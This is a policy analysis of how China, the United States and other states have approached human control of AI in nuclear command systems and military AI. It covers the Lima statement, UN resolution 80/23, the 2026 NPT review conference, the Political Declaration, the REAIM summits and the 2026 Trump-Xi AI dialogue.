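The last two rows imply that software must not be able to send or carry out a launch order that no person has given. If it could, humans would no longer control the decision in any useful sense. The sentence does not otherwise restrict AI in the communications network or the missile.

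A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that China's warning software reports forty incoming missiles and puts the chance of a real attack at 97 per cent. A language model summarises the intelligence for the Central Military Commission and ranks three responses, with an immediate counterstrike first. Xi has eight minutes to decide. He reads the summary and approves the strike. It then emerges that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, not missiles.

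China would have complied with the Lima statement, because a person made the decision, even though nearly everything he knew came from software. The three-power pledge would also have required human control of the assessment and the advice. That might not have prevented the mistake, but an officer with the authority to question the 97 per cent figure would have had a chance to do so.

The sentence also does not specify when a person must decide. In peacetime, a leader could approve a rule that missiles launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions on Chinese soil and the leadership stops responding. The Soviet Union built a roughly similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, though it left the last step to officers in a bunker. Most people would probably consider a fully automatic version a breach of the Lima sentence, but a government that had built one could reply that a human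 had made the decision in advance.

The sentence also does not cover steps short of using the weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China keeps its nuclear forces at a "moderate" level of alert and raises it on the commission's order when the country is under nuclear threat. If the commission raised the alert because of faulty software, American satellites might detect missile launchers leaving their bases, and the United States might raise its own alert level in response. This could start a crisis even though no one had decided to use a nuclear weapon.

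Still, the sentence excludes the worst case, in which a machine starts a nuclear war by itself. The narrow promise was also easier to agree on, because everyone understands roughly what it means to decide to use a nuclear weapon. A promise about all of NC3, which the two countries define differently, would have needed long negotiations.

### The UN's wider demand

Mexico tried to extend human control to the rest of the system. It began consulting other governments in July 2025 and introduced a draft resolution that October in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

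In the resolution, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, whether or not they use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies, if they have not already done so, affirming this and stating that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks them to tell other countries how they carry out those policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

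In the preamble, the Assembly explains why it wanted to cover more than the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could distort the information that reaches decision-makers and leave them less time to act. It could also malfunction, produce convincing falsehoods or give hackers a way in. Most of these dangers arise in the steps before the decision, and Xi and Biden left those steps out.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that the resolution's demands are not binding. Mexico assured the committee that the draft created no new process and had no budget implications, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but complained that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition in an attempt to win over the nuclear powers, which rejected it anyway.

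No country with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution. Bjertén and Varella (2025) reported in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* that the committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly voted 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel), and the others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear-armed countries, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

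Britain and France thus voted against a text whose preamble quotes their own pledge on "informing and executing" decisions. The preamble does not mention that the United States had joined this wider pledge in 2022. It separately notes the Lima sentence and urges other countries to follow it. It quotes Xi and Biden as affirming "to" maintain human control, leaving out "the need", which makes their sentence read slightly more like a promise than it did in Lima.

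The three Western powers objected that the text did not reflect how AI might improve NC3, according to Mennesson and Harjani. That objection is about balance and does not reject human control. But the resolution also goes further than the 2022 pledge, because it covers whole systems and not only critical actions. For example, software might reroute a message around a damaged cable in a few milliseconds. Engineers can test it and officers can switch it off, but nobody can approve each change of route. A government might reasonably wonder whether testing and the ability to switch it off would count as human control.

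Russia's delegate raised a more basic objection, telling the committee that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be "speculative". He wanted the countries with nuclear weapons to discuss the matter first. Russia has a point about definitions, but governments could have worked on them under the resolution, which calls for "common understandings".

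Some governments friendlier to the text also had doubts. India said humans would make its nuclear decisions but AI might improve nuclear command, control and communications, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text neglected what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons.

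### Why China abstained

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that China explained its vote to the committee. Mennesson and Harjani briefly describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. But those powers gave different reasons, so it is unclear from their summary whether China agreed with Russia that the resolution was premature, with the West that it was one-sided, or with both.

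On 30 October 2025, China's delegate told the committee why China would vote against a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament. He objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and argued that countries should take transparency measures voluntarily, according to their own circumstances. If China applied the same reasoning to Mexico's draft, it would have disliked the request that nuclear powers publish their AI policies and report on them.

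That would be a weak reason for abstaining. Mexico's text made the reporting voluntary and protected national security. China publishes white papers on arms control and could have met much of the request by adding a sentence to the next one. Saying that no machine will initiate a nuclear launch would not reveal where China keeps its missiles or how its officers communicate.

The scope of the demand may have been a bigger obstacle. China is building up its early warning and rapid response capabilities, where AI could be especially useful. If it supported human control over the whole of NC3, other governments could ask what role people play in its new warning systems. China has not given this as its reason, but the same concern would apply to every nuclear power that is modernising, and none of them voted yes.

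Abstaining also did China less diplomatic harm than opposing the resolution would have. The other four NPT nuclear powers, which had asked for recorded votes, all voted no. China could tell the 118 supporters, many of them developing countries whose backing it seeks on AI, that it was the only one of the five that had not opposed them.

The same day's votes suggest that China becomes more cautious as resolutions deal more directly with particular weapons. China neither opposed nor abstained on a general resolution about AI in the military domain, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It was one of seven countries that abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 to 6. The nuclear resolution was more specific than either about how a government should run its forces.

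The vote shows that China was unwilling to extend the Lima sentence to all of NC3, but not that it opposes human control of the other steps. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. A commitment there would have been stronger than the UN resolution in one respect, because the conference works by consensus, so all five recognised nuclear powers would have had to accept it.

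China restated the Lima sentence in its national report but did not ask the conference to build on it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) contains twenty-five proposals for what the parties should agree on, and none mentions AI. China did not leave AI out for lack of space, since the paper covers American missile defences, Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines and the release of water from Japan's Fukushima power plant.

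China's speeches followed the same pattern. In his speech to the conference on 29 April, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called for a treaty or political statement on no-first-use and for the countries with the largest arsenals to lead on disarmament (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). He did not mention AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), delivered in the committee on disarmament, made the same case in more detail and did not mention AI either.

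Other governments wanted the conference to address AI. An early draft of the final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and many countries supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Several wanted a firmer requirement that nuclear powers always maintain effective human control over decisions to use the weapons. That requirement was close to what Xi and Biden had affirmed, so China could have supported it without promising anything new.

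China does not seem to have opposed the drafts' language on AI in nuclear command and control. InDepthNews (2026) reported that only Russia did, and the language was later dropped from the text. If that account is right, China was willing to accept in an NPT document something it had declined to vote for at the General Assembly. This may be because the conference was discussing a broad statement of principle, whereas Mexico's resolution asked nuclear powers to publish policies and report on them.

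The deletion made little difference. The conference closed without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The main dispute was over Iran. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it.

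China also had an earlier chance to bring the five nuclear powers together on AI. It coordinated their regular talks from August 2024 to August 2025 and convened a meeting of their experts in Dubai in December 2024, weeks after Lima. In its national report, China says the experts discussed nuclear policy and strategic risks, but it does not mention AI or any attempt to get the other three powers to adopt the Lima sentence. This is a little surprising, because a Chinese official had proposed in January 2022 that the five discuss AI.

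### Should no-first-use come first?

China's priorities at the conference reflect its long-standing view that the greatest nuclear risk comes from governments that plan to use nuclear weapons first and seek an absolute advantage over their rivals. It therefore wants all nuclear powers to give up first use, which it calls the "logical first step". China sent the other four powers a draft no-first-use treaty in January 1994 and is still promoting the idea.

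China also points to the size of its arsenal. It has several hundred nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand. It says those two countries should make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts before China joins disarmament negotiations. Sun dismissed an American proposal for multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others, and said China had "no interest" in such attempts.

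China maintains that because arsenals and policies differ, there are "no universally applicable nuclear transparency or risk reduction measures". A country with a smaller force may depend more on secrecy to protect it. China also argues that its unconditional no-first-use policy is "the most practical measure of transparency", since it tells other countries when China would use nuclear weapons.

Chinese officials have not explained in these texts how the argument applies to AI, but there is a good case that it does. If China and the United States both truly gave up first use, an officer who saw a warning of attack would have more reason to suspect a software error. Each leader could also wait for confirmation, because neither would be planning to win a war by striking early. More time and less suspicion between the two countries would make almost every AI mistake in NC3 less dangerous, whereas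 a promise about who makes the final decision does not reduce the pressure on that person.

China can also point to the American weapons that create some of this pressure. In its national report, it complains that the "Golden Dome" missile defence programme, launched in January 2025, aims to defeat missiles before they leave the ground. If American AI could find China's mobile launchers and American interceptors could stop the few missiles that survived an attack, China would have a strong incentive to fire quickly on warning. The expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has made it harder to reassure Beijing that it will not face this situation.

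But none of this shows that human control has to wait. Human control over threat assessment would help China avoid breaking its no-first-use pledge after a false warning. A government serious about never striking first therefore has more reason than others to keep people in charge of its warning systems.

The argument about numbers is even less relevant to AI. Large arsenals make a nuclear war more destructive, and it is fair to ask the countries that own them to cut first. But a single missile launched in error from an arsenal of any size could start a war. A country with a smaller arsenal may even face more pressure to rely on fast software, because a surprise attack could destroy a larger share of its weapons. China could also promise human control without giving up any weapons.

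China's nuclear arsenal is still a distant third in size, but its growth is also making it harder for China to claim that it is in a different class from the two largest powers and that restraint is mainly a task for others. In November 2025, the American delegate told the First Committee that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War. Days earlier, China had objected to a reference in the Japanese draft to the "three states with the largest nuclear arsenals", which it saw as a way for Washington to avoid its own responsibilities.

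Resolution 80/23 does not call for inspections of China's command system, and the three powers did not ask for them in 2022, so China's worry about secrecy carries less weight. China also expects other countries to value its no-first-use pledge, even though they cannot verify it. If that pledge can build trust without verification, it is hard to see why a promise on AI and nuclear weapons could not.

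China proposed a no-first-use treaty more than thirty years ago, but the United States still will not rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because its allies rely on them for protection. If AI safeguards had to wait for such a treaty, they might come long after armed forces had built AI into their warning and planning systems. China did not insist on this order in Lima, where Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons although Biden had offered neither a no-first-use pledge nor cuts to the American arsenal.

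## How do China's positions compare with Western declarations on military AI?

Chinese and Western officials both say that military AI must comply with the laws of war, that people remain responsible for what it does, and that someone must be able to stop it. Western governments have set out in more detail how armed forces should do this, while China puts more weight on the balance of power between countries and on access to technology. But Western governments no longer share a single position. Since 2025 the United States has turned against international texts on military AI that its allies still support, including a UN resolution much like one it had voted for a year earlier.

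### The American declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy grew out of American defence policy. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. On 16 February, the State Department unveiled a version for other countries at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, places the Declaration within an approach called "responsible AI", in which armed forces keep developing AI but adopt safeguards against accidents and unlawful strikes. Many governments and campaigners wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons instead. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for one, called the American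 text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

The United States hoped to define irresponsible conduct "in far more granular detail" than the summit's statement did, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). At first no other government publicly endorsed the US text. American diplomats then negotiated changes with possible supporters, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 countries had endorsed it.

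By March 2024 the Declaration had 54 endorsers, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At a State Department meeting that month, the endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. More than half of the endorsers were European, but they also included Japan, Singapore and Libya. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* lists Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries missing from the group. It quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, who called the group a "hodgepodge of nations" and pointed out that the countries with the most worrying military AI were absent.

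### What endorsers promise to do

The Declaration's final text has ten measures. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) prints them with a commentary. Steene helped develop the Declaration at the Pentagon. The measures apply to all military AI, from weapons to payroll and promotion software. They are not legally binding, and each describes what states "should" do, but endorsers declare that they "will" carry out the measures and publish appropriate information about how they do so.

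Suppose an army wants software that searches drone video for rocket launchers and recommends targets to artillery officers. Under the Declaration, the army should first define what the software is for, such as finding launchers in open country by day. A narrow purpose makes the software easier to test. The army should also take steps to ensure that it uses the software lawfully. The Declaration mentions legal reviews, in which lawyers check whether a new weapon would comply with the laws of war, only as an example of such a step.

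Senior officials should oversee the software's development and deployment because a mistake could kill civilians. In the United States, with some exceptions, senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. Developers should also document their data and methods so that defence personnel can audit them. Steene and Jenks make clear that these personnel are the country's own, so a foreign government would have no right to see the documentation.

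Testing should continue for as long as the army uses the software. If the software keeps learning from new video, engineers should monitor whether its safety features still work. This approach is more practical for learning systems than China's 2022 proposal, which would ban learning weapons only if they also met four other conditions. Officers should learn where the software tends to fail, partly to counter automation bias. The army should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the software off.

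These measures would probably prevent many mistakes, but none of them prohibits a weapon or sets a minimum time for the artillery officer to check a target. The text relies heavily on the word "appropriate", and each government decides what that means for its own forces. An army that allowed five seconds per target could argue that it had trained its officers well and tested the software thoroughly.

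### Why the nuclear clause disappeared

The February 2023 draft also had a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, in the same words as the 2022 pledge by Britain, France and the United States. Negotiators removed it, and none of the ten final measures mentions nuclear weapons. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) explains that many of the countries joining the Declaration did not want to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought such limits would help legitimise the weapons. On this account, the objection came from countries without nuclear weapons, and China had no apparent part in it.

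The deletion weakens any argument that China's absence from the Declaration shows it rejects human control of nuclear weapons, because the final text does not address that issue. Britain likewise promised nothing about its nuclear forces when it endorsed the Declaration. Depp thought the deletion would have little effect on American policy because the Pentagon had already committed to human control in 2022. He recommended taking the clause to the regular talks among the five NPT nuclear powers, which would have raised the issue directly with China and Russia.

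### Three summits, three documents

China's attitude is clearer from the REAIM summits, all three of which it attended. In The Hague in February 2023, 57 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a Call to Action. They agreed to continue discussing military AI and invited countries to develop national policies for it. The organisers, the Netherlands and South Korea, had not invited Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the document. China was evidently willing to support a text from a Western-backed summit, though this one contained few demands.

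The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted it. The United States supported it, but China did not. The Blueprint included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, similar to the clause dropped from the Political Declaration. The White House had already disclosed that China would not make such a commitment, so the clause is a plausible reason for China's refusal to support the Blueprint.

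Two months later, though, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when he met Biden in Lima. His statement was narrower than the Seoul clause, so China may have objected to the clause's breadth. China may also have preferred to make the concession to an American president, from whom it could get something in return.

Eighty-five countries attended the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, but only 35 endorsed its outcome document, Pathways to Action, before the summit ended. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements later that month. An undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. Neither China nor the United States is on the list, which makes Pathways to Action the first REAIM document that neither supported.

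| Text | Endorsers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Did not endorse | Wrote the first draft |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 60 at the summit | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

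China did not endorse Pathways to Action, even though it has no nuclear clause. The nuclear clause in the Seoul document may explain why China declined to endorse it, but cannot fully explain why China has kept its distance from REAIM.

About two-thirds of the 45 endorsers of the Western-backed text on military AI are European. But they also include Pakistan and Georgia, two founding members of WAICO, China's organisation for civilian AI. So a country can join WAICO and still endorse the text.

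The low number of signatories in A Coruña had causes beyond the document itself. Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Washington and Beijing also sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

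That would be a pity, because Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) contains practical ideas. It recommends that governments report incidents, appoint an official to coordinate the responsible use of military AI, and keep records that let investigators trace what a system did. It also suggests that they consider crisis-communication arrangements and, where security allows, visits to each other's facilities. It warns that methods of checking AI may fall behind the technology, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work).

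### Votes at the United Nations

China looks more cooperative in the UN General Assembly, where the texts on military AI have been more general. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 (*UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024), which affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies throughout the life of military AI systems. The United States voted in favour. China later submitted its views under the resolution, and in 2025 the Secretary-General published his first report on the subject, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

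A follow-up, resolution 80/58, passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained. When a committee approved the text in November, the five opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

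That objection seems exaggerated. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly had asked for three days of informal talks in Geneva and a factual summary of them. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that governments and non-governmental organisations held the talks from 15 to 17 June 2026, and that this was the first UN gathering of its kind. An informal exchange of views cannot control anybody's technology. Treaties may often begin with such talks, but the United States could still have refused to join any treaty that followed.

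China's position also committed it to little, since the resolution did not require any army to change a weapon or disclose a system. But China declined to support resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems. Its votes are good evidence that it wants the UN to discuss military AI, but weaker evidence that it would accept detailed UN rules.

### The texts clause by clause

China has no single counterpart to the Political Declaration, so the Chinese column below combines its 2021 position paper, its 2022 proposal on autonomous weapons, the Global AI Governance Initiative and its February 2026 speech at A Coruña. The Initiative has only one sentence on military AI, and using it alone would make China's positions look vaguer than they are.

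| Subject | China's texts | Political Declaration | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Military AI in general; the proposed ban covers only some lethal autonomous weapons | All military AI, including office software | AI throughout the military domain |
| Human control | Relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, and people should be able to suspend them | Trained people make informed judgements and can switch systems off | Software that supports decisions should not replace human judgement; the degree of human involvement depends on the situation |
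| Legal review | Comply with international humanitarian law | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews | Conduct legal reviews in line with existing obligations |
| Testing | Risk-based testing of AI in general; different rules for different military systems | Rigorous testing for defined uses throughout a system's life | Testing and validation, with certification where appropriate |
| Nuclear weapons | Not covered; the Lima sentence is separate | Not covered; the draft clause was dropped | Not covered |
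| Forum | The UN | Meetings of endorsers, alongside other forums | Summits with industry and researchers, alongside UN work |
| Binding force | None so far; open to a treaty banning a narrow class of weapons | None | None |
| Technology access | Equal right to develop AI; no technological monopolies or coercive measures | Not covered | Training and technology cooperation for developing countries |

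China's wording on human control is firmer than the American Declaration's. China says that relevant weapons "must" be under human control, whereas the Declaration never requires human control in those words and focuses on informed judgement. The practical difference is smaller, because China's 2022 proposal would allow highly autonomous weapons as long as people could suspend them. Under both approaches, a drone could probably choose and attack a target without a person approving that strike.

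Western governments are more specific about legal review. In A Coruña, Chinese officials asked countries to comply with international humanitarian law but described no procedure for checking whether a new weapon does. China is still legally required to review new weapons because it belongs to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that treaty, although it conducts such reviews as a matter of policy. China's treaty duty is stronger than anything in the Declaration on this point, though outsiders know little about how it carries out the reviews.

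### Where they agree

Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks countries broadly agree on the core principles. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Geiss named three in a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing: humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, people must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. The texts support him on the law and, in general terms, on human control. He overstates the agreement on nuclear command, since no nuclear-armed country voted for resolution 80/23. The nuclear powers agree more closely that software should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

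The texts also agree on responsibility. In Pathways to Action, governments recognise that states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility. China had made the same point in its 2021 paper.

China and its Western counterparts would also treat dangerous systems more strictly than harmless ones. China calls this "tiered and categorized" management. Steene and Jenks explain that under the Declaration, testing should be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are more serious. An army following either approach could buy scheduling software with few checks but spend years testing a missile that selects its own targets.

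China's position may even overlap with Western declarations on software that only advises commanders. Pathways to Action states that such software should "support, not replace" human judgement. A month later, in criticising American forces, Jiang Bin of China's Defence Ministry also objected to giving AI too much influence over war decisions. A diplomat could cite his remark and ask China why it had not endorsed the document.

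### Where they differ

The larger disagreement is over the purpose of the rules. The Declaration and Pathways to Action mostly cover how an armed force should build, test and use a system. China's texts cover some of this too, but they also address why a country wants the system and how it would affect the balance of power. In Spain, for example, Li Chijiang repeated China's request that countries stop seeking absolute military advantage. The Declaration has no such clause, and an American fact sheet says it preserves countries' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly.

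China's point deserves more attention than it usually gets in Western discussions. Good testing reduces the danger of accidents, but it can also make a rival's weapons more vulnerable. For example, the United States could develop software that finds mobile missile launchers with almost perfect accuracy. If the software passed every test, lawyers approved it, and its operators knew exactly how to turn it off, it would satisfy the Declaration. It would also frighten Chinese commanders more than a badly tested system that often mistook lorries for launchers.

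China's request would not solve this problem either, because no government admits to seeking absolute advantage, and China does not say how much advantage is too much. Even a country with modest aims could kill many civilians if it rushed an unreliable drone into service, a danger the Western measures address much better.

The two approaches also differ on access to technology. China combines calls for restraint in military AI with demands for access to AI. At the UN in October 2026, Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry again called for both stronger arms control and more cooperation on peaceful technology, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Pathways to Action moves slightly towards China's position on access by supporting technology cooperation for developing countries and recognising "existing asymmetries" between them and others. But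 it does not criticise export controls, and Western governments are unlikely to accept a text on military AI that does.

### Why China stayed out

The Foreign Ministry's account of the A Coruña summit gives no reason for China's refusal. The fullest explanation comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. According to Geopolitechs, Jin argued that phrases such as "responsible use" were vague and that the text did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had developed military AI early. He wrote that the text could entrench Western technological dominance at a time when China was catching up and needed room to develop its own systems. These arguments fit what Chinese officials say elsewhere, although a reporter's article is not official policy.

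Jin's complaint about vagueness is odd, because China itself asks countries to be "prudent and responsible" without defining either word. His arguments also conflict, since a document too vague to restrain anybody can hardly limit China's room to develop weapons. The more convincing concern is that an early political text could shape later, stricter rules, and China would then have to follow standards that others had written. But that is usually a reason to take part in the drafting, and Pathways to Action already includes several ideas that China favours.

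He also thought China and the United States shared some reasons for staying out. Each fears the other would break rules that nobody could verify, and the technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it. This argument may well be right about binding limits on weapons, but it is less convincing about a voluntary document that mainly calls for testing systems, training people and keeping records, since an army benefits from doing these things even if its rivals do not.

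Western critics make the opposite complaint, that China prefers broad principles because they leave its armed forces free to act as they choose. The texts partly support this. Li Chijiang called for prudence and human control in A Coruña, while the document China declined to endorse describes tests, records, training and investigations. An officer could turn most of those measures into instructions more easily than a call for prudence.

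The criticism is less fair about prohibitions, because China has at least proposed banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons. The proposed ban is precise but would hardly affect an army, and China's guidance on what armies should do day to day is vague. The American text is fairly detailed about procedure but contains no ban, so campaigners for a treaty have good reason to be dissatisfied with both countries' positions.

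### Are the Western groups closed?

Chinese officials often object to "exclusive groups", and Jin accuses Washington of writing "small-circle" rules with its allies. This description fits the Political Declaration fairly well, since the United States wrote the first draft, negotiated the final version with countries willing to join, and set up further talks among the endorsers. Depp advised Washington to prioritize countries where it hoped to base autonomous systems, such as the Philippines, because disagreements about AI might make it harder for their forces to work with American ones. He was writing as an outside analyst, but a Chinese official could reasonably read this as advice to use the Declaration to strengthen American alliances.

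However, the endorsers included non-allies and came from every inhabited continent, and they promised to promote the measures to the rest of the world. China could dislike having no say in the draft, but it would be wrong to call the declaration an alliance document.

China's objection is weaker against REAIM. China attended all three summits and endorsed the first summit's document, and the third drew 85 countries. REAIM also presents its work as complementing the UN's, and Pathways to Action refers to the UN resolutions and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. However, the organisers left Russia out of the first two summits, which supports China's objection.

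Some Chinese experts would accept a much smaller group. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in China's army, said at the same event as Geiss that China and the United States should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. Zhou does not speak for the government, but his proposal is hard to reconcile with the principle that every country should have an equal say. A rule that only those two countries had agreed on could be very useful, but others might find it as exclusive as any Western declaration.

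### After the American turn

Until 2025 Washington could say that it offered detailed safeguards and that China refused to join them. That contrast has largely disappeared. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The strategy replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and allows AI for "any lawful use".

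The Political Declaration covers more than lawful use because a system can be legal and still unreliable. Its other measures include training officers to recognise software's mistakes and giving senior officials a chance to stop a project.

The administration's formal position on the Declaration is unclear, but parts of the older approach survive at home. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that places responsibility for AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees considerable continuity with Biden's policy in how the memorandum assigns responsibility, according to an analysis by Fudan University. In Congress, the Senate's draft defence bill contains rules for military AI and autonomous weapons, while the House version would have the Pentagon update its own directive, according to Arms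 Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Neither draft had become law at the time of that report.

The change is clearer abroad. The US administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks, although a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). This weakens the Declaration even if the United States never formally withdraws. The endorsers can still carry out its measures, but it is hard to see who would persuade more countries to join when its founder opposes such frameworks.

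China has gained from this without changing its own policy. It can point to its record on resolution 80/58 and to Washington's "no", and tell developing countries that it supports the UN while the United States obstructs the UN. But China's texts are no more specific than before, and it also declined to endorse Pathways to Action. China is now best compared with the countries that did endorse it, a mostly European group that also includes Japan, South Korea and others. These countries accept more detailed safeguards than China does and, unlike the current American administration, want to discuss them internationally.

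The Council on Foreign Relations asks whether such middle powers will keep developing rules if the great powers become more distant. They could, and doing so would probably make their armies safer, but they cannot reduce the suspicion between the American and Chinese armed forces. Geiss thinks a binding global convention is unrealistic for now and has suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He would like the United States and China to discuss this with each other.

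## What did Trump and Xi agree about AI in 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. The two AI agreements that both governments have published date from the September summit in Washington. The leaders agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China did not confirm this in its account of the meeting, and neither Bessent nor China mentioned nuclear weapons in connection with AI.

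### Beijing, May

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported that the leaders wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control experts use "strategic stability" for a situation in which no nuclear power would gain by striking first, but Trump and Xi used it much more loosely, for the relationship as a whole. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, concludes from the two governments' accounts that they meant different things by the term. Washington presented the visit as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine.

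Trump and Xi seem to have agreed in principle to open official talks on AI, but there is little public evidence. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of newly announced channels for dialogue. Fudan University credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. According to Asia Times, Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue on 21 July, two months before Xi was due in Washington.

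### Washington, September

Trade officials prepared the September agreement. On 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). None of the three commands any forces, which may have made AI easier to discuss, but also means that they negotiated the AI channel without being able to speak for the armed forces that might need it.

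Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, and each government then published its own summary. Xinhua published China's as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight. The White House published the American summary as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The two governments' passages on AI are nearly identical, apart from the name they use for the technology.

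| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Topic | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
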